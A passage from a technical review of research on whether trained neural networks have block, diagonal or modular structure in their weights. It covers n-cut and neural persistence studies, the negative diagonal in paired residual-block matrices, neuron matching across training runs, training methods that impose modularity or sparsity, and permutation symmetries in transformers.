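Girrbach and colleagues trained MLPs with two to four weight matrices, hidden layers of 50 to 650 neurons and two activation functions on three image datasets, with 20 networks for each combination. They shuffled every matrix and tested whether the distribution of neural persistence had changed. It changed significantly in 60 of 72 tests for the first matrix, which receives the image, and in none of 144 tests for the later matrices. In those later layers, neural persistence mostly reflected the variance of the weights.

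However, neural persistence does not test for blocks. Girrbach and colleagues prove bounds on it that depend mainly on the largest weight in each row and column, and they use "spatial structure" to mean the concentration of large weights on certain rows or columns. A 256×256 matrix made of four perfect blocks, with every weight at 0.5 inside them and zero outside, has a neural persistence of 0.506. A typical shuffle of its weights has 0.502. The values are close because the spanning tree needs 511 connections and only three of them have to cross between blocks. Girrbach and colleagues give 0.02 as a good bound on the variation between training runs, so a difference of 0.004 would be too small to distinguish from that variation. The n-cut would be zero for the blocks and far above zero for the shuffle.

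The results also cover different parts of the network. Neural persistence is calculated for one matrix at a time, while Filan and colleagues' n-cuts combine all the layers. In their MLPs, the first matrix contains about half of all the weights, so it could account for much of the clusterability. The two findings are therefore compatible.

The later layers may also have more structure than the lack of significant results suggests. Each shuffled matrix has the same variance as the trained matrix it came from, but the test treats the trained and shuffled values as independent samples, which makes small, consistent changes hard to detect. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), which measures distances between neurons' incoming weights, takes the 2023 result as a reason to control for weight scale, and notes that that result does not establish the same limitation for other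 topological measures.

Later work did find concentration in hidden layers under certain conditions. In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) trained MLPs with equally wide hidden layers and a single output. After training, neurons with a large share of their layer's total absolute incoming weight tended to also have a large share of its total absolute outgoing weight. These strong neurons were connected to each other in successive layers, forming a channel from input to output that alternately widened and narrowed.

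The channels appeared on all four datasets, but only when the initial weights had low variance. Some networks without channels were still accurate. The dependence on initial weights may partly explain why Girrbach and colleagues found no concentration, though the studies also used different statistics. A channel is not block structure, because differences in strength alone do not lower the n-cut below its chance value.

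### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest recent repeat of the n-cut experiments. Zhang studied DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Each transformer block contains an MLP with one hidden layer. Zhang clustered the graph of each MLP and subtracted its n-cut from the average n-cut of its shuffled copies, so a larger gap means more structure.

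| Model | Gap to shuffles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 83.7% |
| Further training, no pruning | 0.27 | 81.6% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 1.03 | 61.5% |

The original model was already easier to divide than shuffled versions of it, and pruning widened the gap. Further training without pruning did not widen it, so pruning caused the increase. The largest gap came with a loss of 22 percentage points in accuracy, so it is less relevant to networks that people would use.

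Zhang also shuffled only the surviving weights of the model with 70% pruning. The gap then fell from 0.54 to 0.33, close to the original 0.27. Most of the added structure therefore lies in which weights pruning removed, and little in the sizes of those that remained. This agrees with the earlier results on small MLPs. Most of the transformer's MLPs are many layers from the pixels, so the result also makes it unlikely that only a network's first layer has groups.

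There is less evidence from other kinds of network. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that the weights of a language model called BDH develop positive modularity during training. Modularity compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected by chance, given each neuron's total connections. For groups fixed in advance, random connections give a value of about zero. But if the groups were chosen by a search, a positive value is weak evidence without a control. A picture of BDH's strongest connections suggests a dense core with a sparse periphery, which resembles a channel more than separate blocks.

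In recurrent networks, ordinary training seems to produce little block structure. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) gives a modularity of −0.005 for the recurrent weights of ordinarily trained networks. That value is for two groups of neurons chosen in advance, so other groups could have gone unnoticed. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) sorted neurons by which of two choices they responded to. In its baseline network, connections within the two groups did not clearly differ from connections between them.

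A network whose neurons do not fall into groups may still have modules made of mixtures of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for such modules using a learned linear transformation of the network's activity. Control experiments tested whether the transformation was flexible enough to create modules by itself, and it could not do so for arbitrary labels. Such modules can be spread over all the neurons in a layer, and then no reordering of the weight matrix would reveal them.

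## Where does diagonal structure come from?

Blocks connect groups to groups, whereas a diagonal pairs items one to one. Which items it pairs depends on the matrix, and diagonals appear in three very different matrices:

| Matrix | Rows and columns | What a diagonal entry measures | What the analyst has to reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of a layer | Neurons and inputs | The weight from one input to its own neuron | The neurons |
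| Output matrix times input matrix of a residual block | The same list of coordinates twice | How a coordinate affects its own update | Nothing |
| Similarities between two networks | Neurons of one network and neurons of the other | How alike two matched neurons are | The neurons of one network |

### One neuron for each input

When each neuron relies on a different single input, sorting the neurons reveals a diagonal that holds nearly all of the squared weight. Random weights produce only a faint diagonal. In a 512×512 matrix of independent Gaussian weights, the largest entry in each row, summed over all rows, accounts for only about 2% of the squared weight, so no ordering could put more than that on the diagonal. A layer with one input per neuron cannot combine inputs, so one would expect it mainly where a task treats its inputs separately.

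### A network in 97 pieces

A much less obvious diagonal came to light through a puzzle. In Jane Street's *I dropped a neural net*, the trading firm gives solvers the layers of a trained network in no particular order and asks them to put it back together. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, describes one solution. The network has 48 residual blocks, each of which takes a list x of 48 numbers and computes

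x + W_out ReLU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each block adds an update to x instead of replacing it. W_in has 96 rows, one for each hidden neuron in the block, and 48 columns. W_out has 48 rows and 96 columns. A final layer turns the last block's output into one prediction. The input and output matrices can be told apart by their shapes, but their shapes don't show which ones belong together, and there are 48!, or about 10⁶¹, ways to pair them.

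To see what a correct pair looks like, Park trained a network of the same design on the puzzle's data and multiplied the two matrices of each block. Entry (i, j) of the 48×48 product W_out W_in measures roughly how coordinate j of x affects the update to coordinate i, ignoring the ReLU and the biases. Every block's product had a visible line of negative entries along the diagonal, so each coordinate tends to reduce itself.

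No reordering of neurons can create or destroy this pattern. A compensated permutation P changes the matrices to PW_in and W_outPᵀ, and it cancels in the product:

(W_outPᵀ)(PW_in) = W_out W_in

Rescaling a ReLU neuron cancels in the same way. The rows and columns of the product don't need sorting either, because every block adds its update to the same 48 coordinates. The diagonal is hidden only when the matrices come from different blocks or when the neurons are permuted in one matrix but not the other.

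A diagonal in the product does not mean that each neuron serves one input. In this example with two neurons, both neurons use both inputs, and no ordering gives W_in a diagonal:

```
   W_in            W_out          W_out W_in
 1    1         -0.5  -0.5         -1   0
 1   -1         -0.5   0.5          0  -1
```

### Why the diagonal is negative

Park derives the sign from a condition on how a block responds to small changes in x. The block multiplies a small change by the matrix J = I + R, where R = W_out D W_in. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active at x and a 0 for every neuron that ReLU has set to zero, so R varies with x. The derivation makes three assumptions, in which E stands for the average over inputs:

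- The block preserves the size of small changes on average, E[JᵀJ] = I. This condition, called dynamic isometry, keeps the training signal from growing or dying out as it passes through many layers.
- Each neuron is active for half of the inputs, E[D] = ½I.
- The update does depend on x, so R is not always zero.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(RᵀR) is the squared Frobenius norm ‖R‖². Then

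```
E[(I + R)ᵀ(I + R)] = I
E[R + Rᵀ + RᵀR] = 0                subtract I from both sides
2 E[tr R] + E[‖R‖²] = 0            take the trace
tr(W_out W_in) + E[‖R‖²] = 0       E[tr R] = ½ tr(W_out W_in)
```

so the trace of W_out W_in equals −E[‖R‖²], which is negative. Intuitively, adding something unrelated to x would make changes larger on average, so a block that preserves their size has to subtract part of x as well.

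The smallest example is a block with one input and one neuron, x − 2 ReLU(x). It returns x when x is negative and −x when x is positive, so its slope is always 1 or −1 and it preserves the size of any small change that stays on one side of zero. If x is positive half the time, R is −2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average of R² is 2. The product of the weights is −2, which matches the formula.

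The isometry doesn't have to be exact. Without the first assumption, the same algebra gives

tr(W_out W_in) = E[‖J‖²] − 48 − E[‖R‖²]

for a block with 48 coordinates. E[‖J‖²] is 48 under perfect isometry, and the trace remains negative as long as E[‖J‖²] exceeds 48 by less than E[‖R‖²].

The second assumption is less secure than the first, because the proof needs every neuron to be active half the time and Park reports only the share of active neurons in each block. The trace of W_out W_in is the sum, over neurons, of the dot product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If some neurons are active more often than others, their terms count for more in E[tr R], so the two sums can differ even when half the block's neurons are active on average.

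The proof also concerns only the sum of the diagonal, so it does not imply that all 48 entries are negative or that they stand out from the rest of the matrix. In the puzzle network, the traces ranged from −13.5 to −7.4, so the average diagonal entry was between −0.28 and −0.15.

Other residual networks can have the opposite sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the directions of each neuron's input and output weights in 12 language models. In the early-middle layers, most of the neurons that could be classified this way strengthened the direction they detected, while those in later layers tended to weaken it. Strengthening neurons contribute positive terms to the trace. These neurons differ in type from Park's, so the formula above doesn't carry over directly, but adding a block's output to its input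 clearly doesn't always produce a negative diagonal.

### Mismatched pairs as a control

Park scores each candidate pair by the ratio introduced earlier, the absolute trace divided by the Frobenius norm. Of the 48 × 48 = 2,304 candidate pairs, 48 are correct.

| Product | Trace divided by norm |
|---|---|
| Independent random entries, typical value | 0.14 |
| 2,256 wrong pairs | 0.00 to 0.58 |
| 48 correct pairs | 1.76 to 3.28 |
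| Identity matrix or any multiple of it | 6.93 |

If the 48² entries are random and independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the trace is a sum of 48 entries and has standard deviation s√48, while the norm is close to 48s. The ratio is therefore about |z|/√48, where z is a standard normal variable. The largest of 2,256 such |z| values is typically about 3.5, which gives a ratio of about 0.5. The largest ratio observed among the wrong pairs is 0.58, which corresponds to |z| = 4.0. If the wrong pairs were independent of one another, at least one would reach that level about one time in eight, so their ratios look much like chance. The correct pairs lie 12 to 23 standard deviations from zero.

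Mismatching pairs of matrices is a stricter control than shuffling their weights. It keeps each matrix intact and removes only the relationship between the two, so a diagonal that came from one matrix alone would still appear. It also requires no search for an ordering, because the order of rows and columns is fixed.

Jane Street supplied the original network's predictions for 10,000 rows of data. After pairing the matrices, Park ordered the 48 blocks by swapping neighbours until the error stopped falling. The rebuilt network reproduced the predictions exactly, which independently confirms the pairing. The retrained network suggests that the diagonal is not specific to one training run, though both networks had the same design and the same data.

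Even in correct pairs, a uniform diagonal explains only 6% to 22% of the squared weight in the product (the square of the ratio, divided by 48). The pattern is still easy to detect because the trace adds up 48 small diagonal entries of the same sign and excludes the much larger remainder of the matrix.

Other solvers' scores show how much of the signal is in the diagonal. In *I dropped a neural net*, Arkved divided the sum of the absolute values of the diagonal entries by the norm of the remaining entries, and this score also recovered the blocks. Arkved's explanation is that a block returns its update to the same coordinates it reads, so some link between each coordinate and itself is natural. This would explain a diagonal of either sign, whereas Park's argument implies a negative one.

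The solver in *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* measured how well the main directions of the two matrices line up among the 96 neurons, giving more weight to directions with large singular values. This score equals the Frobenius norm of W_out W_in, so it measures the size of the product and ignores where the large entries are. Picking the best score in each row was enough with Park's ratio, but with this score only 4 of the 48 correct partners ranked first in their row, and the median rank was 12th. The Hungarian algorithm still recovered all 48 pairs, probably because an output matrix with large weights scores highly with every input matrix, but a one-to-one matching can use it only once.

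### Matching neurons across training runs

The last of the three diagonals comes from comparing two networks. Separately trained networks may learn similar neurons but store them in different positions. To match these neurons, an analyst makes a table of similarities, with the first network's neurons as rows and the second's as columns, and runs the Hungarian algorithm on it. The analyst then uses a compensated permutation to put the second network's neurons in the same order as their partners, which moves the matched pairs onto the table's diagonal.

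Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this in *Convergent Learning* for four image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. They measured similarity as the correlation between two neurons' activations over a large set of photographs. In the first convolutional layer, which has 96 channels, the similarity table had no visible order before matching and a partly bright diagonal afterwards. When they paired each channel with its most correlated channel in the other network, allowing several channels to share a partner, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some features had a close counterpart in the other network and others had none.

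Forcing the matching to be one to one made some pairs much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the sixth must pair with an almost unrelated neuron. A dark cell on the diagonal can therefore mean that the other network lacks a feature, or only that it splits the feature across a different number of neurons.

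Comparing two networks with a shared training history can also produce a diagonal. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) shuffled the neurons of a trained network and compared their incoming weights with those of the original. The table of cosine similarities was a scrambled diagonal, with one high value per row. In their main example, a VGG-16 layer, matching neurons by these high values restored the original order completely, even after they had trained the shuffled copy for a further 2% of the original training time. This works because the copy's neurons descend from the original ones, so it is not evidence that separate training runs arrive at the same neurons.

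A 2026 study, *Latent States in Neural Networks*, uses matching to compare networks trained on data from different periods. It divides Reddit posts from 2013 to 2018 into 35 periods of 60 days, and Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2022 into 56 periods of 90 days. For each period, it trains ten classifiers with different random seeds, matches their neurons to a shared set of average neurons, and updates the averages until the matching stops changing.

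Before matching, the networks' weights grouped by random seed. Afterwards they grouped by period, and successive periods formed a path. Some of this grouping is expected, because matching networks within a period makes them more alike regardless of the data. But the matching doesn't use the order of the periods, so it cannot explain the path.

The study then used the weights to divide each timeline into phases. Classifiers did better on other periods from their own phase than on equally distant periods from another phase. The difference in F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, was 0.027 on Reddit and 0.006 on Yelp. This is better evidence than the grouping, because it depends on the networks' predictions, which matching doesn't change. However, finding the phases in the weights helped only a little. Without the adjustment for distance, the Reddit gap was 0.109, and cutting the timeline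 into equal parts gave 0.104. The matching also doesn't correct for the rescaling of ReLU neurons, so two equivalent neurons can still appear far apart.

### Copying numbers in a sorting transformer

A diagonal is easiest to interpret when both axes have the same labels. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a small transformer to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. It has one layer with two attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head, they multiplied the weight matrices along the path from input tokens to output tokens, which gives two 52×52 tables whose rows and columns are the 51 numbers and a separator:

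W_OV = W_E W_V W_O W_U

W_QK = W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

W_E turns tokens into the model's internal vectors, and W_U turns those vectors into scores for tokens. The other four matrices belong to the attention head. An entry of W_OV measures how much attending to one number raises the score of another as the next output. An entry of W_QK measures how strongly the head attends to one number when the current number is another. As in the residual block, the order of the internal units does not affect these products.

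In W_OV, a positive diagonal means the head copies the number it attends to. In W_QK, high values just above the diagonal mean the head attends to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Together, these two patterns sort the list. If the unsorted list is 8, 3, 5 and the model has just written 3, the head attends most to 5 and copies it.

Shuffling the tokens into the same random order on both axes would preserve the diagonal of W_OV, because each token's row and column would move together. But it would scatter the band in W_QK, which appears only when neighbouring rows stand for neighbouring numbers.

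The diagonal of W_OV began to form within the first hundred training steps. At first both heads copied overlapping sets of numbers. Later they divided the numbers into contiguous ranges, and each head had a positive diagonal only in its own ranges. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with wide gaps from the training data, reducing the average gap between neighbouring numbers from 4.7 to 2.2, one head instead learned to copy all the numbers. The other developed a negative diagonal across the whole range and suppressed copying, which in this model made correct predictions more confident. The sign of the diagonal therefore depends on the head's role, and one layer can contain both signs.

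An earlier post on the same task, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* (2024), describes a single-head model that sorted perfectly after about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in its W_OV. The post attributes them to a symmetry of the task, since sorting depends on the difference between two numbers, not their size. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, two-headed models had fainter stripes and noisier tables. When the training lists contained sorting errors, the two heads no longer divided the numbers into ranges, but a clear diagonal still formed.

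## Can a network be trained so that its structure is visible?

Sorting a trained network's neurons cannot reveal blocks if large weights link every neuron to every input. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training so that the weights gather into groups or near the diagonal as the network learns. The resulting network differs from the one ordinary training would have produced and is often less accurate.

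### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark point out in *Seeing is Believing* (2023) that the training loss and the usual penalties on weights don't depend on how the neurons are numbered. But in a brain, a long connection uses energy and space and delays the signal. The paper's method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), similarly penalizes long connections in an artificial network.

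BIMT spaces the neurons of each layer evenly along a line and stacks the layers one above another. If x and x′ are the positions of two connected neurons, measured as fractions of the layer's width, the length of their connection is

d = A|x − x′| + y*

where A is the width of the network and y* is the distance between layers. Training then minimises

prediction error + γ(Σ d|w| + Σ y*|b|)

where the sums cover all weights w and biases b, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With A = 0 this is an ordinary L1 penalty. For the formulas below, A was 2 and y* was 0.1, so a connection straight to the next layer cost 0.1 per unit of weight, while one across the full width cost up to 2.1. Between two layers of equal size, the length grows with the distance |i − j| from the diagonal of the weight matrix, so the penalty favours a band.

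Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, so it can fail to shorten long connections. Suppose a neuron on the left has all its connections on the right. To shorten them, gradient descent would have to shrink that neuron's weights while a neuron on the right took over its function, and the prediction error could rise in the meantime. BIMT avoids this by swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, whenever that lowers the penalty. A swap is a compensated permutation, so it doesn't change the predictions.

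The four-neuron network from the first section shows the effect. We can score an order by multiplying each absolute weight in W₁ by the number of places between its input and its neuron, then adding up the results. The scrambled order n1, n2, n3, n4 scores 35. Exchanging n1 and n4 lowers the score to 11 and puts the neurons in each pair next to each other. Then exchanging n4 and n2 lowers it to 7.

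Trying every permutation would take too long, so every 200 training steps, BIMT picks the neurons in each layer with the largest total of absolute incoming and outgoing weights. For each of them, it makes the swap within the layer that reduces the penalty most, if any does. Inputs and outputs can move too, but Liu and colleagues kept image pixels in place.

On a task with two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃, training with only an L1 penalty gave a sparse network without clear modules. A distance penalty without swaps left some long connections. Combining the distance penalty with swaps gave two parallel modules. The error was lower than with L1 alone and slightly higher than with no penalty.

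### Formulas and algorithmic tasks

Liu and colleagues chose three sets of formulas whose structure they knew in advance:

- In the first, one output depends only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃. The network split into two separate parts, one for each output.
- In the second, the outputs are x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Only three neurons stayed active in the second hidden layer, one for each square.
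- The third is the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One layer had a single active neuron, whose value closely followed the quantity under the square root.

The price varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate formulas | error | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares | error | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | error | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
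| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest at most. That is fair for the accuracies, but the error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold from a very low level.

The network trained on addition modulo 59, where 40 + 30 gives 11, had three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so each module probably supplies only part of the answer. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority decision, but a vote among three reliable modules should survive the loss of one.

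The other algorithmic task was to combine two of the 24 permutations of four objects. Only nine of the neurons that represent each permutation stayed active. A possible reason, from group theory, is that each permutation can be represented by a 3×3 matrix, which has nine entries. Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce the nine neurons' values with a linear transformation of the matrix entries, but the best fit left 56% of the values' squared size unexplained, so the network did not simply store these matrices.

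Chance also affects which modules form. In the addition task, random changes of about one millionth to the initial weights led to quite different connections near the output, although Liu and colleagues found similar tree-like shapes in all the networks. Two networks trained with BIMT on the same task can therefore have different diagrams. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later extended the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and added methods for extracting the modules.

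### Pushing down the eigenvalues

The clusterability regulariser, which Filan and colleagues introduced in 2021, encourages neurons to form separate groups without assigning them positions. The graph Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group, so adding its second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues to the training loss pushes the network towards four groups.

Gradient descent can lower an eigenvalue λ because λ changes smoothly with the weights, as long as no two eigenvalues coincide. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the coordinates of two connected neurons in the solution of Lx = λDx, scaled so that xᵀDx = 1. Increasing the absolute weight between them changes λ at the rate

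(xᵢ − xⱼ)² − λ(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)

If the neurons are in different groups, their coordinates are far apart and the rate is usually positive, so the penalty weakens the connection. If their coordinates are equal, the first term is zero and a stronger connection lowers λ.

Filan and colleagues tested this on MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels. They kept the networks small because calculating the eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem they noticed too late to fix. The table gives averages over ten networks, with the n-cut measured for 12 groups.

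| Regulariser | Pruned | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the regulariser lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks even more. Much of the reduction therefore came from a change in the distribution of the weights, which shuffling preserves. With pruning, most regularised networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions, but they misclassified 10.4% of the test images, compared with 6.6% for pruned networks without the regulariser.

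Clusterable initialisation requires less computation, since it changes only the starting weights. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of c tags. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1), which keeps the average absolute weight the same. With c = 10 and β = 0.6, the factors are 0.6 and 4.6.

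In MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this worked better than the regulariser did in the smaller networks. After pruning, the average n-cut on digits was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles and 8.88 for pruned networks with ordinary starting weights. Test accuracy was 98.3%, against 98.4% with ordinary starting weights. All ten MLPs, five trained on digits and five on clothing, had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffles, both before and after pruning.

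The method had much less effect in CNNs. Small CNNs did only about 1% better than their shuffled versions before pruning and no better afterwards. The comparison is uneven because Filan and colleagues used a weaker setting for CNNs, β = 0.8.

A more recent penalty does target CNNs. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) added a "clusterability loss" that discourages interaction between clusters. They report that the networks learned smaller circuits (parts of a network that perform a particular task) and that these circuits did not overlap.

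### Order in a recurrent layer

A network can also have a direction without having groups. Song (2025), in *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, studied layers in which every neuron connects to every other and the signals circulate for several rounds. Song wanted to know whether training would make the signals flow mostly one way, as they do in a feedforward network. The measure is

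orderedness = 1 − min (absolute weight below the diagonal / total absolute weight)

where the minimum covers all orders of the hidden neurons. Weights below the diagonal carry signals backwards, so an orderedness of 1 means that some order has no backward connections. Two hidden neurons connected only to each other, with a weight of 3 one way and 1 the other, have an orderedness of 0.75.

Untrained layers already had an average orderedness of 0.67, partly because the measure uses the most favourable order. Song trained layers on two tiny tasks. In XOR, the layer has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and in Sine it has to average the sines of two numbers. The table shows the average change in orderedness over ten runs, with pruned but untrained layers as a control.

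| Weights removed | Untrained control | XOR | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Smallest half | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.086 |
| Random half | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.104 |

Training without pruning had little effect on orderedness. Removing the smallest weights during training raised orderedness by 0.077 more than in the control on XOR and 0.047 more on Sine. Random pruning produced larger increases, but most or all of them also appeared without training. An order in which few connections run backwards is easier to find when there are fewer connections.

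Song reports that pruning did not harm performance. The extra order was modest and varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.06 for pruning small weights. Results at other levels of sparsity varied too much to establish a trend. The matrices never developed the separate blocks above the diagonal that would correspond to the layers of an ordinary MLP.

### Neighbours and sparse weights in transformers

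The score in section two adds up the distances between the weights of neighbouring neurons. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, used a similar score, TopoLoss, as a training penalty. They placed neurons of a small vision transformer on a grid and penalised the squared distance between the weights of grid neighbours. At the strongest setting, accuracy on 100 classes of photographs fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

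In networks trained with the penalty, the 16 neurons most active for a class were 6.1% closer together on the grid than in networks trained without it, where they were scattered almost randomly. A difference this small would be hard to see in a picture. The penalty had a clearer effect on these neurons' influence on the output, which was 2.79 times that of random sets of neurons, compared with 1.68 times without the penalty.

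Weight-sparse training removes connections but does not assign neurons positions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the fraction of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

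To see whether this made the models simpler, they used 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same overall prediction loss. The one for quotation marks has nine connections between 12 nodes, so a reader can follow it in a diagram without sorting a matrix.

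The drawbacks are far greater than for the small networks above. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Larger matrices with the same number of non-zero weights gave better predictions and smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

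### Does imposed structure explain ordinary networks?

A network trained to have modules may well have them, but this does not show that ordinary networks do too. Clusterable initialisation supports this objection. Its tags were random and unrelated to the images, yet training produced networks with low n-cuts and almost unchanged accuracy. A task can evidently be learned with the neurons divided in many ways, including arbitrary ones chosen by an experimenter.

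Individual weights also appear easier to interpret in sparse models than in dense ones. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and they tested the rules on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models. They held up for 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and for 0.4% in another dense model.

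One reply is that if a structured network performs well enough, people can use it instead of the ordinary one, and its modules then describe the network they rely on. This is realistic for a small network that fits a scientific formula, but much less so for a language model that needs hundreds of times the computation.

Researchers can also use structured networks to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. In Liu and colleagues' addition task, two of the three modules arranged the numbers in a circle. The distance penalty made this pattern easier to see than in earlier studies, which had found such circles in networks trained without BIMT, but only after transforming the networks' internal values.

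Gao and colleagues found a similar link in a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is evidence of a shared weakness, although a different mechanism could cause the same error.

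Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal values into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They chose both signals by hand, and the training had already rewarded the sparse model and bridges for reproducing the dense model's predictions. They describe the results as preliminary, and the idea that sparse and dense models share the same basic circuits is still a hypothesis.

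## How do the methods apply to transformers?

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. Reordering applies directly to the feed-forward layers because they contain hidden neurons like those in an MLP, but other parts of the model have different rules for reordering.

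| Part | Reorderings that preserve the function | What has to change together |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | Any order, chosen separately for each layer | The layer's input, gate and output matrices |
| Attention heads | Any order of whole heads | The head's query, key, value and output matrices |
| Coordinates inside a head | Any order and most mixtures, with exceptions | Query with key matrix, value with output matrix |
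| Residual-stream coordinates | One order for the whole model | Every matrix that reads from or adds to the stream |

### Feed-forward neurons

The simplest feed-forward layer is the network with one hidden layer from the first section, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the same formula for its compensated permutations. Unlike neighbouring hidden layers in an ordinary MLP, feed-forward layers don't share a weight matrix, because the residual stream lies between them. Each layer can therefore be reordered independently, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out.

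Many recent language models use gated layers, which compute

W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron has a row in W_gate, a row in W_up and a column in W_down. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that moving all three together preserves the function. An analyst could therefore choose an order from one of the matrices and test it on the other two.

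In a gated layer, multiplying a neuron's row in W_up by any non-zero number, even a negative one, and dividing its column in W_down by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The sign and brightness of a row of W_up are therefore partly arbitrary. The neuron's row in W_gate generally can't be rescaled this way, because its product with the input passes through φ, so it is safer to compare neurons by their rows in W_gate.

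### Whole heads and the residual stream

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reorders heads by moving each head's four matrices as a unit. Each GPT-2 layer has 12 heads, which can be arranged in 12! = 479,001,600 orders. Some newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value matrices and so have to stay in the same group. Eight heads in two groups of four have 2! × 4! × 4! = 1,152 orders, compared with 40,320 for eight independent heads.

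The order of coordinates in the residual stream is far more constrained. Every layer adds to the same vector, so coordinate 17 has to mean the same thing throughout the model. *ARO* (2026) states that if the stream is rotated, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must use the same rotation. The same applies to reordering, so an analyst can't sort the residual coordinates separately for each layer.

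The normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, determines which changes besides permutations preserve the model's output. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, so flipping the sign of a single coordinate changes the result. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average, and Sweeney proves that it allows independent sign flips as well as permutations. In seven models, random permitted changes altered the output scores by at most 0.00013. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by more than 100.

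These signs matter when matching coordinates between two models. Sweeney scrambled the coordinates and signs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to recover the original order from correlations between activations. The Hungarian algorithm recovered only about half the order from signed correlations, because a coordinate with a flipped sign has a strong negative correlation with its true partner. It recovered the whole order when given absolute correlations instead.

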